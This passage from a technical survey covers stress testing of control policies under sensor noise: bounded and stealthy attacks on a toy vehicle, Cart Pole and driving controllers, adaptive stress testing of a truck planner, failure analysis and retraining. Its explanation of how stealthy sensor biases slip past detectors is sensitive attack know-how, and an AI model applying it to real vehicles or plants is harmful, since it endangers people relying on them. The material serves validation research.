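The attacker can spread this budget over many steps or concentrate it on a few. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood penalty is half the sum of the squared errors, so a budget of B caps the penalty at B²/2 nats. The most likely failure is therefore the one that needs the smallest budget. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also limits the whole sequence of errors. Both studies use the limit to prove a minimum level of performance, not to rank failures by likelihood.

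### A bounded attack on the toy vehicle

Suppose that an attacker can add an error of up to 3 standard deviations to each of the toy vehicle's ten observations and wants to push the vehicle as far out as possible. Every error in the same direction helps, so the best attack uses the full bound at every step. The final displacement is:

0.1 × 3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 0.3 × 6.513 = 1.95

The vehicle ends almost 2 units out, and 1 unit counts as a failure. Under independent Gaussian noise, the ten errors lower the log-likelihood by ½ × 10 × 3² = 45 nats, compared with 10.8 nats for the most likely failure. The attack is therefore about 700 trillion times less likely than that failure.

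The attack becomes more likely as the bound gets tighter:

| Bound on each error, in standard deviations | Final distance from the centre | Failure? | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | No | 5 |
| 1.54 | 1.00 | Yes | 11.8 |
| 2.16 | 1.41 | Yes | 23.3 |
| 3 | 1.95 | Yes | 45 |

The smallest bound that allows a failure is about 1.54 (10 divided by 6.513). At that bound, only a constant error causes a failure, and it is just 2.6 times or so less likely than the most likely failure. An engineer would learn much the same thing from either error sequence.

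The two sequences still differ. The most likely failure ends with an error of 2.16, so an attacker limited to errors of 1.54 could not produce it. An attacker limited to 2.16 could, but would have no reason to, because using the largest allowed error at every step pushes the vehicle further.

If the sensor has a constant bias instead of independent noise, the difference disappears, because the most likely failure is then the same constant error of 1.54.

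Even a tight bound doesn't always give a likely failure. For the version of the vehicle that corrects 90% of its observed offset at each step, the tightest successful attack is about 80 times less likely than the most likely failure. The attacker adds early errors whose effect soon fades, because there is no penalty for errors within the bound. A tester can reduce this problem by removing each error from a successful attack in turn and checking whether the system still fails.

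These examples suggest that attacking a real policy with a large fixed bound reveals little about chance failures, because the attack doesn't favor perturbations smaller than the bound. Repeating the attack with smaller and smaller bounds until it only just succeeds gives a failure that is much more likely to matter in ordinary use.

### How close do attacks come to the smallest possible error?

Finding the smallest successful bound requires a strong attack. The minimum-noise study compared its exact search with three published attacks on its Cart Pole policy. It ran each attack 50 times at different error sizes, using a starting state for which the smallest successful bound was proven to be 1.6% of the input ranges.

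| Attack | Smallest error that ever caused a failure | Error that always caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| "Critical point" attack, which uses a prediction model to choose consecutive steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategically timed attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The learned attack sometimes succeeded with errors very close to the minimum, but it succeeded reliably only when the errors were about 50% larger. The two older heuristics needed errors at least eight times the minimum. A tester who used only those heuristics, with errors of up to 10%, would have found no failures and might have called the policy robust.

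The comparison is somewhat unfair to the heuristics, which were designed to attack few steps, not to keep the errors small. They needed to attack about eight steps, while the learned attack perturbed all 15. But the exact search did better even on that measure, finding failures with as few as six noisy steps.

The result is encouraging for adaptive stress testing, which often uses the same kind of learning agent. But it comes from one small network and very short episodes, and a likelihood score is a different objective from the largest error. For such small problems, the exact search could probably also provide a reference answer for likelihood. With independent Gaussian noise, the search would need to find the smallest sum of squared errors that forces each action, and add these sums along a path instead of keeping only the largest error.

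### Attacks that have to look normal

Some attackers also want to avoid detection, which gives them a reason to choose errors that resemble natural noise. This makes their problem more like a stress test.

*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds a bias to a system's natural random disturbance. The attacker maximizes the damage minus a penalty for being detectable. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution of the disturbance with the attack differs from the distribution without it. When the divergence is low, even the best statistical test will often confuse the two.

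If the attacker shifts the mean of unit Gaussian noise by b, the KL divergence is b²/2, and the divergences of independent steps add up. A bias therefore raises the KL divergence by as much as an error of the same size lowers the log-likelihood. Patil and colleagues derive the continuous-time version of this result and find the best attack by simulation alone, without an explicit model of the system. Their attack acts on the system's motion, and they test it on steering and cruise control problems, neither of which uses a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. The study therefore has at most one of the three features, a score closely related to likelihood.

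The toy vehicle shows a trade-off between stealth and damage. Suppose an attacker adds the most likely failure sequence as a bias on top of the ordinary sensor noise. The vehicle then ends at the failure line on average, so it fails in about half of the episodes, and the KL divergence between the biased and ordinary noise is 10.8 nats. A detector designed for this exact attack and able to measure the noise directly would catch 99% of the attacks with a 1% false alarm rate.

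If the attacker reduces the bias until the divergence is only 1 nat, the vehicle fails about once in 1,700 episodes, which is still about 180 times as often as without an attack. The same kind of detector would miss 24% of the attacks and raise a false alarm in 24% of normal episodes. A patient attacker could therefore make accidents much more common while leaving little evidence in any single episode.

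Researchers also study sensor attacks on conventional control systems. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, consider an attacker who adds a bias to some of the sensors of a linear system with Gaussian noise. They design the filter to make the least detectable harmful bias as detectable as possible. At the moment the attack begins, the ordinary Kalman filter is the best choice, whichever sensors the attacker controls. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) also measures stealth by likelihood, using the difference between a filter's predictions and the subsequent sensor readings. Neither study involves a trained policy.

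*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on the observations of a reinforcement learning policy. The attacker minimizes the policy's reward while keeping the KL divergence between normal and attacked observation sequences below a limit, ε. During training, the penalty on detectability increases when the divergence exceeds ε and decreases when it is below ε.

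They tested the attacks on four standard control tasks, with an automatic detector set to raise false alarms in 3% of normal cases. It caught earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. In a separate study, ten people watched videos of two of the tasks. They usually recognized the earlier attacks as suspicious, but judged illusory attacks about the same as normal episodes. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

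This method uses probabilities to measure whether the observations look normal as a sequence, not how likely the sensor errors are. Franzmeyer and colleagues also note that their limit can't be written as a sum over individual steps, unlike the score in adaptive stress testing.

For example, suppose the toy vehicle is equally likely to start on either side of the centre. It starts 0.61 units to the right, but the attacker makes it appear 0.61 units to the left. The controller moves it right, and at every later step the attacker shows the position that a vehicle starting on the left would have reached. The observations look like a normal return to the centre. After ten steps, the vehicle is actually 1.01 units to the right and has failed.

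The observed and true positions move by the same amount at each step, so this undetectable attack is a constant bias of 1.22 units. If the sensor's standard deviation is 1 unit and its errors persist, a bias of that size could easily occur by chance. If the standard deviation is 0.01 units, the bias is 122 standard deviations and would practically never occur by chance, but the observations would look just as normal to the controller. An undetectable attack can therefore be extremely unlikely as a natural fault.

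### An opponent or bad luck?

Likelihood scoring is the wrong test for an intelligent opponent, because the opponent does not draw errors from a noise model. Someone who can forge a satellite signal may be able to shift a drone's observed position by 50 metres as easily as by 1. With independent Gaussian noise, the toy vehicle fails about once in 300,000 episodes, but it fails every time if an opponent can shift every observation by 1.54 standard deviations. The low natural failure rate therefore offers no protection against an attack. The risk depends on which sensors the opponent can reach, how far they can shift the readings and whether anyone would notice.

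The failures that bounded attacks find may never happen by chance. This is clearest for designed image patterns. Making a policy resistant to them might not prevent any accidents caused by ordinary sensor noise.

Some evidence suggests that resistance to attacks doesn't fully carry over to random noise. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added random errors of a fixed size to the observations of several driving policies. One policy that had been fairly robust to attacks sometimes changed its action by more than 0.2, while changes in the actions of the paper's own policy stayed below 0.15. The difference is small and concerns actions, not crashes. According to the paper, such errors would probably be more uncomfortable for passengers than dangerous.

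Likelihood scoring doesn't automatically exclude designed patterns either. Suppose a noise model gives each of the 28,224 pixels an independent Gaussian error. A designed pattern in which every pixel is off by exactly one standard deviation has about the same density as a typical sample of random noise, because the density depends only on the sizes of the errors. In the simplified policy with equal weights, the likeliest way to change the output is a scaled version of the designed pattern. A stress test that adds independent errors to pixels could therefore return the same strange images as an attack. A noise model based on blur, glare or position errors would be more useful, because it gives the searcher far fewer values to coordinate.

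Hard bounds also help when engineers know little about their sensors. The likelihood of a failure depends heavily on how long errors last, which is difficult to measure. A bound covers every pattern of errors within it, whether independent, drifting or constant. If no error in the toy vehicle's sensor can exceed 1.5 standard deviations, the vehicle cannot fail, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

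That conclusion requires a proof that no sequence within the bound causes a failure. An attack's failure to find one is much weaker evidence, as the older heuristics on Cart Pole show. The conclusion also requires the sensor's errors to stay within the bound, and many sensors occasionally produce much larger ones.

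## What can be done with a failure once it is found?

A search returns a long list of numbers describing the errors that made the system crash. From the list alone, an engineer cannot tell which errors mattered or whether a better controller would have handled them. The trucking study by Warner and colleagues is the most detailed example of what to do next. It uses a likelihood-weighted search and observation noise, but the truck's planner is not a trained policy. Most of the evidence on repair comes from other studies. Some of these tested trained policies, but without a search scored by likelihood.

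### Crashing a commercial truck planner

The commercial planner is hard to crash in the cut-in scenario, even with noise on the other vehicle's observed position. Under random noise, the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of episodes, but the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 episodes. Warner and colleagues then trained adaptive stress testing (AST) and the diffusion-based sampler DiFS for 1,000 episodes each, and evaluated each for another 300.

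| Method | Episodes | Collisions | Mean log density | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable | No collisions |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The costs leave out training. Neither percentage is a failure rate for the truck, since both methods chose the noise to cause crashes.

DiFS crashed the truck far less often than AST, but its crashes were far more likely, by almost 1,400 nats on average. This is surprising because AST is meant to find the most likely failure. One reason may be AST's penalty for safe episodes, which was 5,000 in the main experiment. As with the toy vehicle, a large penalty encourages more noise than is necessary to cause a crash. In the tuning runs, AST crashed the truck 96% of the time with a penalty of 10,000, at a mean log density of −5,360, and 72% of the time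 with a penalty of 1,000, at −2,124.

AST was also very sensitive to its settings. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share of crashes from 96% to 3%. A tester who had started with the higher rate might have concluded that the truck was very hard to crash.

Warner and colleagues warn against comparing these log densities with those of the random runs. A random episode without a collision runs to its full length, so its log density includes every step, while the sum for an AST or DiFS crash stops at the collision. They still describe the DiFS failures as about as likely as random noise, which is hard to check when the lengths differ. The comparison between AST and DiFS has the same weakness if one method crashes the truck sooner. But length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if both methods had the same average log density per step, AST's episodes would have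 to last almost twice as long as DiFS's to produce it.

The AST failure also occurred from nearby starting positions. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away and ran the trained searcher again, the truck crashed in all 100 episodes at each distance.

### From 300 crashes to three patterns

Nobody can learn much by reading 300 noise sequences one at a time. Warner and colleagues summarized them with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which a set of data varies. It treats each noise sequence as a point with one coordinate per time step, and finds a small number of patterns that can be added together to approximate every sequence:

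sequence ≈ average sequence + score₁ × pattern₁ + score₂ × pattern₂ + …

The patterns are called principal components. The first accounts for as much of the variation between sequences as a single pattern can, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on.

They applied this to 300 AST failures and used a clustering algorithm to sort the components into three groups. They then ran the calculation backwards to turn each group into one typical noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". The truck crashed every time they replayed these sequences, both in the original scenario and in similar ones, so an engineer can study three sequences instead of 300.

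The summary loses a lot of detail. Lengthwise errors needed more components than sideways errors, and the first three components explained only 40% of the variance. All the sequences came from one trained searcher, and Warner and colleagues say AST is prone to mode collapse, so the three clusters may be three versions of one failure. The researchers did not apply the analysis to the DiFS crashes, which were more varied but numbered only nine.

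A larger problem is that principal components describe how failures differ from each other, not what causes them. Suppose a tester collects thousands of random failures of the toy vehicle, all on the same side. The failures share the noise pattern that caused them, so their variance along that pattern is only about 4% of the variance of ordinary noise. In every other direction, they vary as much as ordinary noise does. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it would put the cause of the failures last.

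The cause would appear in the average sequence instead. The reconstruction adds that average back in, so an eigenfailure can cause a crash even if the components contain no information about the cause. Replaying the average sequence alone would be an easy way to check how much the components contribute.

This also weakens one of the study's conclusions. The lengthwise errors were more spread out than the sideways ones, and Warner and colleagues infer from this that lengthwise errors affect the outcome more. But their noise model already makes lengthwise errors several times as large, so these errors would probably vary more even if they had no effect on the outcome. Rerunning the crashes with only one of the two kinds of error would be a more direct test.

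### Errors that the crash did not need

The eigenfailures showed that AST first pushed the observed position to the right, even though a collision required an error to the left. Warner and colleagues call the rightward noise unnecessary and attribute it to AST's search for maximum reward.

It's not obvious why rightward noise would raise the reward. The noise model has a mean of zero, so an error to the right lowers the likelihood as much as an equal error to the left. The searcher may not have finished learning. The noise may also have raised the reward indirectly, because the noise model's spread depends on the distance between the vehicles. Or it may have helped set up the failure, as in the taxiing study by Julian and colleagues, where the aircraft left the taxiway only because the search first turned it the other way.

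A tester can check whether the rightward errors were necessary by setting them to zero and running the episode again. If the truck still crashes, they were unnecessary, and the failure without them is more likely than the original. For the toy vehicle, five errors of one standard deviation in the wrong direction lower the log-likelihood by 2.5 nats, so removing them makes the failure about 12 times as likely. The vehicle also ends further out. The backward algorithm, which Koren and Kochenderfer used to improve failures found by other search methods, is more thorough but requires more training.

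Before anyone tries to fix a failure, it helps to remove the observation errors that didn't contribute to it. Otherwise, a developer might spend weeks on how the planner responds to rightward errors that are irrelevant to the crash.

### Was the crash avoidable?

Some crashes don't reveal a fault in the controller, because no controller could have prevented them. Warner and colleagues tested for this by calculating how hard the truck would have had to brake. If a truck is closing in on a vehicle straight ahead, the usual formula is:

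required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, avoiding a collision requires braking at 5 m/s² if the gap is 10 metres and at 10 m/s² if it is 5 metres. The truck can brake at 7 m/s² at most. By this test, four of the nine DiFS collisions were unavoidable and five were failures of the planner. Another ten episodes were near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

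"Unavoidable" is probably too strong a word for the four. The required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, on average, and by then many crashes would be unavoidable, whatever their cause. The time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. Full braking for 2.24 seconds would cut the truck's speed by almost 16 metres per second, which is more than the typical relative speed at impact of about 11 metres per second. These averages may not hold in any single case, but they suggest that the truck could often have stopped in time if it had had the other vehicle's correct position. The 2,000 random episodes without a collision also suggest that the cut-in itself was manageable.

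Observation noise allows a better test than braking distance. The tester can replay the crash with the noise switched off from a chosen step onwards, varying that step to find the last moment at which correct observations would still have prevented the crash. For the toy vehicle's most likely failure, that moment is the final step, when the vehicle is 0.87 units off centre and one exact observation would bring it back to 0.78, inside the limit of 1. The controller probably needs larger safety margins if the last moment comes early, but a second sensor or a consistency check might be enough if it comes late.

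A failure can also be unavoidable in a different sense, if the wrong observations look exactly like a normal situation, as they did for Malili's robot arm. The policy can't learn to recognize such an error, so retraining on the failure can only make the policy more cautious in general. A better sensor may be the right repair.

Another approach is to compare two systems. If one survives disturbances that make the other crash, the crash was avoidable. Lee and colleagues extended AST to search for failures relative to a baseline, and used it to compare ACAS X with the older TCAS. The results increased their confidence that ACAS X would be considerably safer.

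### Changing the reward to get more useful failures

The complaint that AST finds unavoidable failures predates the trucking study. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that AST tended to return crashes in which a pedestrian walked into a stopped car, and to find the same crash repeatedly. They tried to solve both problems by changing the searcher's reward.

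The study used the familiar crosswalk and rule-based driver, so it did not test a trained policy. Its searcher controlled both the pedestrians and the sensor noise, and its likelihood score was approximate.

The first change was to count a collision as a failure only if the car was at fault under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. The rules define a minimum safe distance from the speeds, braking ability and response time of everyone involved. Once two road users are too close both along and across the road, each has to respond properly, for example by braking hard enough. The searcher got credit for a collision only if the car had responded improperly in more than a set share of the time steps.

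The choice of parameters affects who gets the blame. For a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second towards a person standing in its lane, the study's settings give a safe distance of 9 metres. They assume a response time of zero because the simulated car reacts instantly. Raising that to one second would increase the distance to 22 metres. Corso and colleagues advise choosing these values carefully in industrial use.

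They trained one searcher with each reward and ran each 1,000 times. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. In a typical example, the pedestrian walked into its side as it drove past. With the new reward, the car was at fault to some degree in every collision, and in most of them it responded improperly in over a quarter of the steps. In the example they describe, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it. The new reward pushed the search away from reckless pedestrians and towards observation errors. However, the high share of improper steps is not independent evidence of success, because the reward selects for it.

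The second change was a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. Corso and colleagues measured the difference as the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. They tested the bonus with two cars and two pedestrians, running the search for the same number of iterations with and without it.

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
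| A car doesn't brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The number of failures that pointed to a flaw in the driving rose from 0 to 10 out of 25. But the bonus can also make an unlikely failure outscore a likely one just by being different. A tester should use the bonus to find failures, then rank them by log density alone.

A search that changes only the observations cannot make a pedestrian walk into a stopped car, so it avoids the worst version of this problem. It can still find similar failures repeatedly, and a difference bonus might help with that. For observation noise, the bonus should probably compare the vehicle's paths instead of the errors, since two very different noise sequences can cause the same crash.

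### Planning around the errors that cause crashes

One way to use failures is to give them to the controller while it is running. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* does this for a car crossing an intersection with one other vehicle. A diffusion model learns which sensor errors would cause a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model to crash. It takes 25 seconds to generate 1,000 error sequences, which is too slow for driving, so the researchers trained a second model to imitate it in a single step. The second model takes 0.28 seconds.

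At each step, the planner generates 200 error sequences for the current traffic situation, simulates them and keeps the 40 most dangerous. It then plans a path that stays as far as possible from everywhere the other vehicle might be in those 40 simulations. Close to the intersection, where the model can't generate new samples, the planner considers several plausible positions for the other vehicle and takes the most cautious action.

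The new planner collided 11 times in 130,000 simulated runs, and the ordinary driver model collided 29 times in the same number, or 0.85 and 2.23 collisions per 10,000 runs. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but its size is uncertain. By a standard approximation, the ordinary model's true collision rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.3 times the new planner's. The new planner also missed the time limit slightly less often, in 85.6% of runs compared with 86.7%, so its lower collision rate did not come with more delay.

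The experiment shows that the new planner works as a whole, but not that the failure samples are responsible. The planner also replaces a simple driving formula with an optimizer that plans a complete path, and that alone could prevent some collisions. The samples describe how the old controller fails, and the researchers didn't search for errors that would crash the new one. The study uses observation noise and samples weighted by likelihood, but neither controller was trained by reinforcement learning.

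### Training on random errors

The simplest repair for a trained policy is to train it with noisy observations, without searching for failures. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both the benefit and the drawback of this approach. The paper's policy, trained by deep reinforcement learning, decides each month whether a simulated prostate cancer patient should take the drug abiraterone. It observes the patient's level of PSA, a blood marker that tracks tumour size. Pausing the drug at the right times keeps drug-sensitive cancer cells alive, and these compete with the resistant ones.

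The table shows the average number of months before the cancer progressed. The errors were random, independent from month to month, and up to about 20% of the true value.

| Policy | Exact PSA | PSA with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact PSA | 50.4 | 33.0 |
| Trained on PSA with errors | 45.9 | 44.5 |
| Existing rule with fixed thresholds | 29.6 | 16.5 |
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 |

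Training with errors gained 11.5 months when the measurements were noisy and lost 4.4 months when they were exact. On these figures, it gives a better result on average if there is more than about a 28% chance that real measurements are this noisy. The result was stable across three separately trained policies, which all reached about 44.5 months. The fixed-threshold rule lost almost all of its advantage over continuous treatment when the measurements were noisy, so the sensitivity to errors isn't unique to neural networks.

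Part of the damage came through a safety rule that used the same noisy measurement as the policy. The rule required every policy to restart treatment when PSA returned to its original level, so a reading that was too low could delay the restart until after the cancer had progressed. A backup that depends on the same sensor as the policy may fail at the same time.

The study has two of the three features but lacks a search for likely failures. It also leaves out persistent errors. The policy observes the ratio of current PSA to PSA before treatment, so an error in the pre-treatment reading would shift every later ratio in the same direction. Xie and colleagues also trained policies against worst-case changes in how the disease develops, rather than in the measurements. Such a policy reached 38.7 months under PSA errors that were not in its training, compared with 33.0 months for the ordinary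 policy, but it did clearly worse than a policy trained on the errors themselves.

### Training against a learned opponent

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full cycle of finding failures, retraining and testing again. Its controllers, trained with deep reinforcement learning, turn two wind turbines so that the first disturbs the wind for the second as little as possible. Another agent adds errors to the sensor readings to reduce the power output. These errors start at zero and can change by at most a tenth of the permitted maximum at each step, so they resemble sensor drift more than random noise. The study tests trained policies under observation noise but does not score the noise by likelihood.

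In the most successful version, called an arms race, each new controller trains against the latest attacker, and each new attacker trains against the latest controller. In the worst case tested, the best controller from this process produced 7.9% more power than turbines that always face the wind. A controller trained on random noise with a constant bias produced 39% less. In one attack on this second controller, false readings, including one of zero power from the rear turbine, led it to demand angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine. Its training noise had included biases as large as the attacker's, so the size of the biases alone can't explain the damage.

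The 7.9% is probably optimistic. Quick and colleagues picked the best of a series of controllers by its performance against the attackers, not on a fresh set of tests. They also warn that retraining with different random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

The arms race also had a serious side effect. A controller trained only against the latest attacker could lose the ability to handle easier conditions. One could no longer operate with random noise, and another failed even without noise. Training against all earlier attackers together gave better noise-free results in almost every round, but the controller trained this way also began to lose earlier abilities after the eighth round.

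### When a repair makes something else worse

Besides causing forgetting, a repair can backfire by making a policy resistant to one kind of error but more sensitive to others. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies trained with two methods that make them resistant to small designed changes in the image. Zhang and colleagues developed one of these methods in 2020. Korkmaz altered the images in ordinary ways, such as changing the brightness or rotating them slightly.

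Brightness changes that barely affected an ordinary policy caused a policy trained against designed perturbations to fail almost completely. The same pattern appeared for contrast, rotation and compression. Korkmaz argues that designed perturbations mostly consist of fine detail, so training against them gives little protection against broad changes such as brightness.

But the resistant policies did better in some cases. In the game BankHeist, blurring the image reduced an ordinary policy's score by 98% and one resistant policy's score by less than 1%. At the fixed settings used to compare all the changes in two games, most policies' scores collapsed however they were trained, so those results barely distinguish the training methods. The study tests trained policies under observation changes but does not use a likelihood score. It shows that making a policy resistant to attacks can make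 it less resistant to natural changes, but it does not show that this always happens.

Likely failures might be safer to retrain on than unlikely ones, because they come from observation errors that resemble those the sensor produces, though this is only a guess. A policy retrained on a few failures could easily overfit to them, so developers should mix the failures with ordinary noisy episodes and test the retrained policy on errors not used in retraining.

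### Has anyone retrained a policy on AST failures?

No published study appears to have retrained a deep reinforcement learning policy on failures found by AST and measured how much safer it became. Guo and colleagues, who tested a trained policy for keeping aircraft apart, say developers can use the failures to refine the system, but they don't do so themselves. They cite an earlier study of drone traffic management that improved safety by changing the environment settings behind most of the failures rather than changing the policy.

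Lee and colleagues reported the failures they found with AST to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the case for certifying the system, which the aviation standards body RTCA then accepted. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* describes tests on a prototype for small drones and lists guiding changes during development as one purpose of such testing. Neither source gives failure rates before and after a repair.

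Replaying the old failures is a poor way to measure how much a fix has helped. Suppose a search finds only the toy vehicle's failure on the left, and a developer then makes the vehicle aim 0.1 units to the right of centre. The recorded errors now leave it 0.93 units off centre, so it passes. But its total failure probability has risen from 3.3 to 7.2 in a million, because it now fails more often on the right. A new search would reveal the mistake, because the most likely failure now has a penalty of 9.5 nats, down from 10.8.

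A tester who counts old failures without rerunning them could also blame a repaired policy for faults it no longer has. Xu and colleagues point out that a failure recorded during training may no longer be one for the final policy, so they rerun each case with that policy and count only failures that are not already in the training log.

A convincing experiment would also need a control, because retraining on failures gives the policy extra training, which might help by itself. A second policy should therefore get the same number of extra episodes with random noise. The tester would then run a new search on both policies with equal budgets, estimate both failure rates, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

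Running a new search after every change takes a lot of computation. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) describes existing methods as generally starting from scratch when the tested system changes, and proposes reusing what the searcher learned on earlier versions. In four tasks in grid worlds and driving simulations, this had the potential to make the search much more efficient. But if the policy has been repaired, a reused searcher may keep looking where the old failure was. When Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer reused a searcher from a simpler simulator, it sometimes found no failure where a new searcher did. A tester should therefore run at least one search from scratch before concluding that the repair worked.
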